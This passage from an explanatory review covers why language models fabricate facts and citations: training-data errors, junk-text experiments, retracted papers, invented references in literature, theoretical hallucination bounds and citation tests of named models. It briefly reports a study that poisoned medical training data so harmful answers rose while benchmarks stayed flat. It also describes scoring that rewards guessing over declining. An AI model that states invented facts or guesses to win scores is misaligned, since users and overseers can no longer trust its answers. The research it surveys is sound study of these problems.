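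| Simplified texts | 49 false statements with checkable terms | 65% of the terms appear in the training text |

The researchers did not search the corpora for invented references, so the study can't show how often those have a source.

Even the package task, which had the most matches, offers little evidence that models copy plainly false statements, because many of the names are accurate in context. One name that failed the check, rest_framework, is what a programmer should write to use a popular web toolkit that the index lists as djangorestframework. Others, such as my_class and your_project_directory, look like placeholders for the user to replace. Some matches were obsolete packages, parts of other packages or names from programs in other languages.

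### Adding false medical text on purpose

Finding a sentence in a corpus doesn't prove that it caused an error, and *HALoGEN* calls for experiments that could establish the cause. One way is to change the training text and see whether the answers change, as Alber and colleagues did in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

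This is good evidence that the accuracy of training text matters, at least for copied errors. In a corpus as large as Phi-4's 10 trillion tokens, one part in 100,000 is 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, so the same false claim could appear many thousands of times.

The result also suggests that filters would have to remove nearly all misinformation. If 1% of a corpus were medical misinformation and a filter removed 99% of it, the remaining misinformation would still make up about 0.01% of the corpus, ten times the share in the experiment. Ordinary misinformation may do less harm per sentence, though, than text planted to corrupt a model.

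The unchanged test scores are the more worrying result. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers can't rely on benchmark scores as their main sign of safety. Many comparisons between curated and general models have the same problem because they used exam questions. A curated model could repeat fewer dangerous falsehoods than a general model and still get the same score.

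Alber and colleagues also built a filter for the model's responses. It uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of known relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful responses, and roughly four in five of the responses it flagged were harmful. A developer can use such a filter without finding every false sentence in the training text.

### How junk text slows learning

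Training text can also do harm without being false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model stores when useless text surrounds the useful text. They invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Because they drew these details at random, they could calculate how much information each biography held. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A whole biography took about 48 bits, excluding the name.

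Models stored about 2 bits per weight when they saw each biography 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw each one 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the text so that only an eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies and the rest described other invented people. They trained eight times as long, so that the models still saw each useful biography 100 times, and also tried longer runs.

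| Exposures to each useful biography | Other seven eighths of the text | Useful facts stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million other people | As little as 1/20 |
| 300 | 100 million other people | About 1/3 |
| 600 | 100 million other people | About 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 100 million other people | About 3/4 |
| 100 | 1,000 other people, repeated many times | No loss |
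| 100 | 100 million other people, with the useful text marked | About 1/2 |
| 300 | 100 million other people, with the useful text marked | No loss |

At 1 bit per weight, a model with 100 million weights can store around 2 million biographies. If its capacity fell twentyfold, it could store about 100,000.

The junk biographies were as accurate as the useful ones. They were harmful because there were 100 million of them, so the model saw each one less than once on average and learned almost nothing from it. Junk biographies about the same 1,000 people did no damage. If this explanation is right, a myth repeated on thousands of websites shouldn't stop a model from learning other facts, although the model will probably learn the myth too.

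This may weaken the case for scientific corpora, because papers are full of details that appear only once, such as sample sizes, catalogue numbers and individual measurements. A vetted corpus would keep these details because they are accurate, but they may hinder a model that needs to learn drug doses, much as the junk biographies did.

Marking the useful text recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of each useful biography, and the model learned on its own to store the text that followed. They suggest that developers could get the same effect by starting each document with the name of its website, such as wikipedia.org. Unlike Phi's filters, this deletes no text, so rare facts on ordinary websites stay in the corpus.

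These experiments measured how many facts the model stored, not how often it gave false answers. When a model hasn't stored a fact, whether it invents one depends largely on its post-training. Longer training also reversed most of the damage from junk text, so junk mainly makes learning slower and more expensive.

### Retracted papers

Developers who choose scientific text assume it is mostly right. Retracted papers are an obvious exception, because their journals have withdrawn them.

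Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious and well-known problems. The model assessed each paper 30 times. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, it did not mention a retraction in any of these 6,510 assessments, and it rated 190 of the papers at or near the top of the scale. The researchers also gave the model claims from the papers that other scientists had long since disproved, and it called them true in well over half of the cases.

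The ratings alone don't prove much, since a model could rate a well-written abstract highly without having learned anything about the paper. The test of individual claims is more informative, though a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would also do badly on it.

Larger models have similar trouble. An MIT Technology Review article reposted by beSpacific describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The model's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three.

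Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* covers a test of 21 chatbots, which on average recognised fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled as retracted almost 18% of the intact papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with many retractions, compared with about 4.5% of valid papers by other authors. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on Boldt's name rather than on information about which papers had been retracted. In a later test, Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found only a small chance that a model would wrongly dismiss a valid study.

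It isn't surprising that models miss retractions, since journals usually announce them in separate notices and copies of the paper elsewhere may look unchanged. The training data then includes a long article that presents its findings as sound and perhaps a short notice in another document. Elizabeth-Marie Helms, a librarian at Indiana University quoted in Horizons, suggested that "retraction" is just another token to a large language model.

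None of these studies shows that the retracted papers were in the models' training text, which OpenAI and most other companies don't disclose. A developer could exclude retracted papers fairly easily using public lists of retractions, but later papers and reviews that rely on the withdrawn results are much harder to find.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific papers now also contain references that language models made up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each title in two bibliographic databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they couldn't find. Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before chatbots became popular as a baseline and counted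 only the excess as invented.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025. Their data end in August, so this projection assumes that the trend continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result. But the method accepts any reference with a real title, so it misses those where the model made up only the authors or the journal.

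Most papers with invented references have only a few, but there are many such papers. Invented references are more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers by small teams and less experienced authors. Real researchers credited in invented references have on average 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

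Peer review caught few of these references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. On arXiv, which moderates submissions but doesn't send them to referees, an estimated 78.8% got through. This is direct evidence, at least for reference lists, against the argument that scientific text is clean because experts have checked it.

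In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues published a similar audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. The rates in the table come from Healthcare Economist's *The rise in fabricated citations* (2026), which quotes the letter.

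| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references per 10,000 papers | About 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |

The letter describes the rise as more than twelvefold, but the quoted passage gives the rate "per 10 000 papers" without saying what it counts. The rate must count fabricated references, not affected papers, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000. Retraction Watch's headline, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), gives the share of papers affected, which rose about tenfold, while the twelvefold figure in the article's first sentence is the rise in the rate of fabricated references.

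The two audits disagree widely about how common the problem is. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers is roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times higher. The *Lancet* team checked only references that carried a PubMed number and excluded the other 23% (HealthDay, 2026), which probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so many invented references were probably in the excluded group. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real references as invented, if authors now cite more obscure sources than they used to.

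Language models may not be responsible for every case. The letter, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research. Computer science has the problem too, although *GhostCite* (2026) flagged only 2,530 of 2.2 million citations (about 0.1%) at eight leading AI and security conferences as potentially problematic. The period it covered began in 2020, well before ChatGPT.

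### What curation can remove

Curation works best on copied errors, especially when a developer can look up what to delete, as with retracted papers and invented references. The Decoder reports that the *Lancet* team wants journals to check references automatically before publication and to screen papers already in print. A developer could run the same checks on a training corpus. Asking a language model to judge the references from memory would not be enough. In *GhostCite*'s tests, models were right about whether a citation was valid only 38% of the time on average, and most did worse than chance.

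Looking up a reference is also becoming a less reliable way to check that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that don't seem to exist. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented reference will pass if enough authors copy it.

False claims in ordinary prose are harder to remove because there is no index of true statements to check them against. Choosing reputable journals helps, but it doesn't screen out flawed results that nobody has retracted. The experiment by Alber and colleagues suggests that even a small amount of remaining false text can matter if it repeats the same claims.

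Removing text reduces misremembered facts if it leaves the model with fewer one-off details to process, whether or not those details are true. Marking sources may provide much of the same benefit without removing any text. Neither approach is likely to prevent many errors like those in the *HALoGEN* summaries, where the model garbled correct information from its prompt.

Cleaning the corpus probably helps least with invented references, although they seem like the problem it would help most. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn the invented references in today's open-access papers, since developers often train on those papers. That could happen with the few references that many authors copy. But most invented titles probably appear in only one paper, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned almost nothing from text that appeared so rarely in their training data. Meta trained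 Galactica before ChatGPT existed, on a literature with very few invented references, and it still often invented them.

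## Why error-free training text still leaves fabrication

A model trained on a corpus with no false sentences would have no errors to copy, but it would still fabricate. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for one broad kind of fact and calculated a minimum rate of fabrication.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. The date someone submitted a thesis is arbitrary, as is the paper's example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The statement that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

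The theorem assumes nearly ideal conditions. Each document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are independent random draws from a single unchanging source. The model then writes without a prompt, which could otherwise mislead it. Real training differs from these conditions in ways that will mostly add errors, although according to the paper, some differences, such as having several facts in one document, might reduce them.

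### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of "30% chance of rain". Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements. Suppose a model gives exactly 1,000 statements a probability of one in a million each. For the model to be calibrated, those statements together must make up 0.1% of what the source produces. Some may turn up often and others never, as long as the average is right. Miscalibration, written Mis(g, p), measures how far the model's probabilities g depart from this standard, given the source's true probabilities p, on a scale from 0 to 1.

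A calibrated model is not necessarily a good one. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated and useless.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A model might give too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates above some probability threshold. If so, multiplying those statements' probabilities by some common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the average loss. Training should therefore remove most imbalances of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

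### Estimating what a corpus lacks

The proof depends on the probability that the source's next document will state a fact that the corpus doesn't contain. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Nobody can measure it directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus by the number of documents. The result is called the singleton rate.

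This works because removing a random document leaves the corpus without its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a document adds a new fact to a corpus one document smaller, and in a large corpus one document makes almost no difference. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents.

### The bound and its proof

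For a corpus of n documents with S singletons, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

g(H) ≥ S/n − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/n)

Here g(H) is the share of the model's statements that are false, and s is defined so that false statements outnumber true ones by at least eˢ to 1. The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and the facts have many plausible wrong versions, so the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. The formula already assumes an error-free corpus, so it has no term for corpus accuracy.

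The proof has four steps.

1. About S/n of the source's future statements will be missing from the corpus.
2. A calibrated model must give the missing statements, taken as a group, nearly that much probability. Calibration only fixes averages, so some of this probability could shift to observed statements that the model rates as equally likely. But there are so few observed statements, compared with all the plausible unobserved ones, that the shift is tiny.
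3. The model can't tell which of the missing statements are true. The theorem assumes that, given the corpus, they are all equally likely to be true. Since the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, almost none of the probability falls on true statements.
4. Nearly all of it therefore falls on false ones.

A model could avoid fabrication by repeating only statements from its corpus, but it would then predict text badly. In a single pass through a large corpus, most documents are new to the model when it reaches them, so a model that gave new statements no probability would have an enormous loss.

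Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. They describe a program that memorises the corpus, outputs a random observed fact most of the time, and outputs a random unobserved one with probability equal to the singleton rate. The program would be a very poor language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its rate of false statements never exceeds the singleton rate.

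### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 questions about thesis dates with their answers, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. If new questions come from the same source, about 20% of them will concern theses that the corpus never mentions. For such a thesis, a calibrated model spreads its probability over all the plausible dates. If those dates span fifty years, there are about 18,250 of them, so whichever one the model gives is almost certainly wrong. Even if it answers every other question correctly, about 20% of its answers will be false.

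The 2,000 singletons matter because their number indicates how many other theses are missing from the corpus. Under the theorem, the model could still answer the questions about all 2,000 correctly.

The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of theses. If the corpus covered 10,000 theses, with 2,000 mentioned once and 8,000 five times, it would contain 42,000 mentions and the singleton rate would be only 4.8%.

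For a corpus this small, the 20% is an estimate and not a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues give a version of the theorem for models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know":

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. When N is 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, which more than cancels the 20% singleton rate. At the same rate with ten million examples, the term is about 0.04, and a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least 15.8% of the time.

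The table shows what happens to the singleton rate if the developer changes the corpus.

| Change | Mentions | Singletons | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Check every date and find them all correct | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Collect 10,000 more mentions from the same source, leaving 2,400 singletons | 20,000 | 2,400 | 12% |
| Copy the whole corpus once | 20,000 | 0 | 0%, but no longer a valid estimate |

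Checking the dates does not lower the 20%, because the theorem already assumes they are correct. In a real corpus some dates would be wrong, and cleaning would remove the errors that a model copies from them, but those errors are in addition to the 20%.

New mentions help by covering some of the missing theses. They also introduce theses that nobody had mentioned before, so the number of singletons can rise even as the rate falls. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant share of the distinct items appears just once, regardless of sample size.

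Copying the corpus reduces the nominal singleton rate to zero. But the estimate based on that rate relies on independent documents, and a second copy adds no information about the theses missing from the first.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument. They show that a calibrated model can't reliably produce true statements unless it can also distinguish them from false ones.

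Any language model can be tested on a set of statements in which half are true ones from the source and half are picked at random from all E plausible falsehoods. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. If it wrongly accepts a share a of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects a share b of the true statements, its error rate on the test is (a + b)/2.

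Now let the same model write freely. It gave each of the aE falsehoods it accepted a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability of at least a. The true statements it rejected make up a share b of the source, so a calibrated model gives rejected statements a total probability of about b. The true ones can use up very little of that, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of b therefore goes to false statements as well. In total, the model writes something false with a probability of about a + b, which is twice its error rate on the test. In symbols, with V as the number of true statements:

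rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

If the corpus never mentions a thesis, the model can't tell its true date from a false one, so it can do no better on the test than guess, and guesses are wrong half the time on average. If such theses make up 20% of the questions and the model makes no other mistakes, its error rate on the test is 10%. Doubling that gives the 20% from the worked example.

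This version also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by spelling the word out before counting. The two models probably had similar training text, so Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model rather than missing information. They list false statements in the training text, which curation can remove, as another cause.

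### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a reasonable answer with some invented details.

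They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because a model can't otherwise tell how cautious it should be.

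The researchers want the main tests of mathematics, science and programming to use this scoring. They argue that adding more hallucination tests would do little as long as guessing still improves the scores that everyone compares.

The point about expected scores is clearly correct, but the paper doesn't measure how much test scoring affects what developers do in post-training. Phi-4's developers accepted a lower SimpleQA score when they taught the model to decline to answer, so test scoring doesn't determine every developer's choices.

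### What the bound does not cover

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains invented references. Researchers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear in several indexes and on its authors' web pages. Only very recent papers should appear just once in the training text. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Galactica sometimes invented references even though its corpus mentioned the real papers repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

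A corpus of papers could have few singletons among its titles but many among its findings.

The bound also doesn't mean that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, as the bound requires. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

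Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the same theoretical setting and found that hallucination depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that doesn't innovate can't hallucinate, but one that does will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this.

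This seems to recommend that a model repeat what it has read or say nothing. That would be a serious loss for science, because a discovery is by definition absent from the training text. Step 3 of the proof assumes that all unobserved statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) assumes, more realistically, that the training text makes some unobserved statements plausible without settling them, and that each of these is true with a probability between α and β. Among the plausible statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of true to false then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one false statement for each discovery.

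Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with a higher singleton rate made more correct predictions. Removing one-off facts to reduce fabrication might therefore make a model less useful for research. However, a conjecture is a fabrication only if the model states it as fact, and a model can instead present it as a conjecture.

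Earlier researchers used computability theory to prove that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny total probability. They prove that, with enough correct training data, the chance of hallucinating can be as small as one likes. Their proof responds to the computability argument rather than to the argument for the bound, although it appears to contradict the bound.

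Their proof uses a program that memorises every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. The program rarely fails, because the training data almost certainly includes every question up to some length, and longer questions are rare. But with an alphabet of 27 characters, covering all questions of up to 20 characters would take more than 10³⁰ examples by the paper's formula. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examples needed can be huge and say that realistic assumptions about language would reduce it.

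The two results are compatible. If a corpus contains almost every question that anyone will ask, its missing mass is close to zero, and so is the minimum rate of false statements. Suzuki and colleagues set the earlier theorem aside because, in their reading, it concerns training data that follow a different distribution from the real world. That isn't quite right. Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the true distribution, and the gap arises because any finite sample misses something. (In a more abstract setting, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct collections of formal languages that no algorithm can generate below a chosen error rate, even from correct examples alone.)

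### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate while keeping every training statement true. Their first experiments used facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, a genre and a year. They trained a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. Such a model can easily combine parts of true statements into a false one. After the genre "drama", for example, it may add any year that followed "drama" in the training data, regardless of which film it has already named.

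The researchers varied the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others, trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it write 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose almost in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. All the training text was equally accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain any of this increase.

The share of false statements was only about half the singleton rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose as the singleton rate did. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of each effect and did not check it exactly, because effect sizes varied a lot between models.

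Four small language models were fine-tuned on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons.

The theory also implies that a developer could reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated, and Miao and Kearns tested this. They trained T5-small, an early Google model, on biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%. They suggest that the repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so it wrote more about things it had learned well and less about uncertain ones.

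The effect of repeating examples depended on the timing and the model. Repeating them late in training reduced hallucination in both sizes of T5 but increased it in both sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating them early reduced hallucination in GPT-2 by 8–10%. Repeating them both early and late had almost no effect on any of the models.

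These hallucination rates come from free writing, where a model can choose its subject. Miao and Kearns also gave the model a person's name and asked for one detail, such as a birthday. On this test, T5-small's error rate hardly changed after the repetition, while ordinary training continued to lower it slowly. Asking for a specific reference is much like this second test, so repeating a few examples would probably not help much there. Miao and Kearns also warn that repetition might make a model bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

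Their results do give developers a reason to be careful about removing duplicates, which can leave more facts with a single mention.

### When overconfident errors appear

The theorem gives a minimum for a finished model but doesn't describe how errors develop during training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked this in a model with 44 million weights. They invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city, and wrote biographies by filling in sentence templates. The model had to predict these details in wordings it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising sentences.

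Learning went through three phases.

1. The model quickly learned how common each detail was overall, such as how many people attended each university.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a while. It did as well as an ideal guesser who knew the overall statistics but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people, almost in proportion to their number.
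3. It began to link individual people with their own details, and accuracy rose.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who did not appear in its training text. The best response to an unknown name is to fall back on the overall statistics, and the model did roughly that during the plateau. As soon as it began to learn about the people in the training text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the others, even though every biography it had trained on was correct.

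This goes beyond what the theorem requires. For an unknown person, a calibrated model would give each possible birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. It would still name a wrong city when made to answer, but it would not give any one city an unusually high probability. The model in this experiment did give one city an unusually high probability, so it was miscalibrated on unfamiliar names. It may have applied what it had learned about retrieving details from a name to names it had never seen.

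However, the model was less confident about unknown people than about known ones. Post-training could use that difference to teach a model when to decline to answer, as it appears to have done in Gemma with the features for familiar and unfamiliar names.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the model could learn how to recall details from the frequent names and then apply this to the rest. Too much imbalance led to overfitting. Training on a small group of people first and on the whole population afterwards gave better results.

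### Errors on facts the model has seen

Zucchet and colleagues studied people missing from the training text, and the theorem also concerns missing facts. Neither explains why a model would get a fact wrong after being trained on it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured how hard those errors are to remove.

The researchers used Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database in which each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. They turned the entries into short strings and trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights from scratch on these strings alone. Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and had it supply the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the training data contained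 no such entry for that subject and relation. Because the training data contained every correct answer and no wrong ones, the models could not have copied their errors from it.

The smallest training set held about 6.5 million facts. After many passes, the largest model still got around 5% of them wrong. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%. But many questions have several right answers, such as who wrote a paper, and the model then named fewer of them.

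Getting down to 5% took two things that developers normally avoid.

- **Many passes.** The models needed at least 20 passes to come close to their lowest error rate, while developers typically train on web text for one or a few.
- **A very large model.** The best models were about ten times as large as the size that earlier research on training efficiency, known as the Chinchilla study, recommends for that amount of training.

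A rough calculation shows why the usual model size is too small. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stores about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures to each fact. At that rate, the largest model in this study could store about 250 bits per fact, which is plenty for a name or a date. A model a tenth of that size could store about 25 bits, enough for a date but too little for many song titles. Limited capacity can therefore explain many of the smaller models' errors, but probably not the last few per cent that remain in the largest model.

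With model size and the number of passes held fixed, training on ten times as many facts led to a higher error rate. More data usually improves a model trained on ordinary text. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary text repeats many facts and patterns, whereas almost every entry in the database was something new to memorise. A corpus of scientific papers probably repeats less than ordinary text but more than the database.

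Every model was wrong at least half the time when it had to infer facts that were not in the training data. These errors began to increase after many passes through the data, even though the same training helped the models remember what they had read.

The largest and longest-trained models made fewer errors, but those errors were also harder to detect. Hron and colleagues trained separate detectors to recognise wrong answers, and the detectors did worst on the output of these models.

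These models were small by current standards. The strongest models of 2026 have stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so scale has evidently solved much of the storage problem for well-covered facts. For facts that appear only once, Hron and colleagues' results suggest that memorising them reliably would take a lot of compute, and they propose letting the model look facts up instead, which might take less.

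## Looking up papers instead of remembering them

OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions, looks facts up, as Hron and colleagues suggest. It searches 45 million open-access papers, nearly as many as Meta used to train Galactica, but it keeps them in a database and reads the relevant passages when someone asks a question. How much this helps depends on how often models invent references when they cite from memory, which several recent studies have measured.

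### Citing from memory in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist. Another 64 were real papers with errors in their details, most often in the DOI, a code that identifies a publication online. In total, 56% of the references were invented or had errors, a little less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract. A working DOI did not prove that a reference was real, because 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to unrelated papers.

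The share of invented references was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest literature of the three. This resembles Galactica's results, where invented references were less common when the correct paper was more widely cited. Narrowing the topic had a less clear effect. When the review was about digital treatments instead of the disorder in general, the rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Some of these reviews had only about 20 references.

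*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers 69,557 references from ten models. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). These rates include some real papers, because the matching rule combines title, authors and year, so a reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year fails. All ten models did worse on requests for recent papers than for foundational ones, which more documents mention. When at least three models named the same paper, it was real 95.6% of the time. If models invent titles by guessing, they will rarely invent the same one.

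The newest of these tests, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the team behind the *Lancet* audit of published papers. The team removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026 and 98.4% for the worst model, the small Ministral 3B. When the test included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest always produced the fewest real papers with a working identifier.

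Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2% of requests, largely because it declined 52.1% of them. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented references for 13.0% of requests, which is higher than Opus's overall rate but lower than its rate when it answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined more than 3% of the time.

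Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest, probably in part because many later papers cite a work by its first author alone, so the other names appear less often in the training text. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 named real papers about equally often (76.6% and 77.6%), but only 19.9% of Sonnet's responses were correct in every detail, compared with 54.6% of Opus's, which no other model exceeded.

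The study also tested whether models copy invented references. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, but the models hardly ever reproduced it. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fake titles, where 1 means identical, and the identifiers almost never matched. Some of the published fakes probably appeared too late to be in the older models' training text. Still, this is good evidence that models mostly make up new references, as we would expect if gaps in memory cause the problem.

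### How OpenScholar works

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). The system answers a question in six steps.

1. **Paper store.** The developers split the papers into 234 million passages of about 250 words and put the paper's title in each one. A small model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects.
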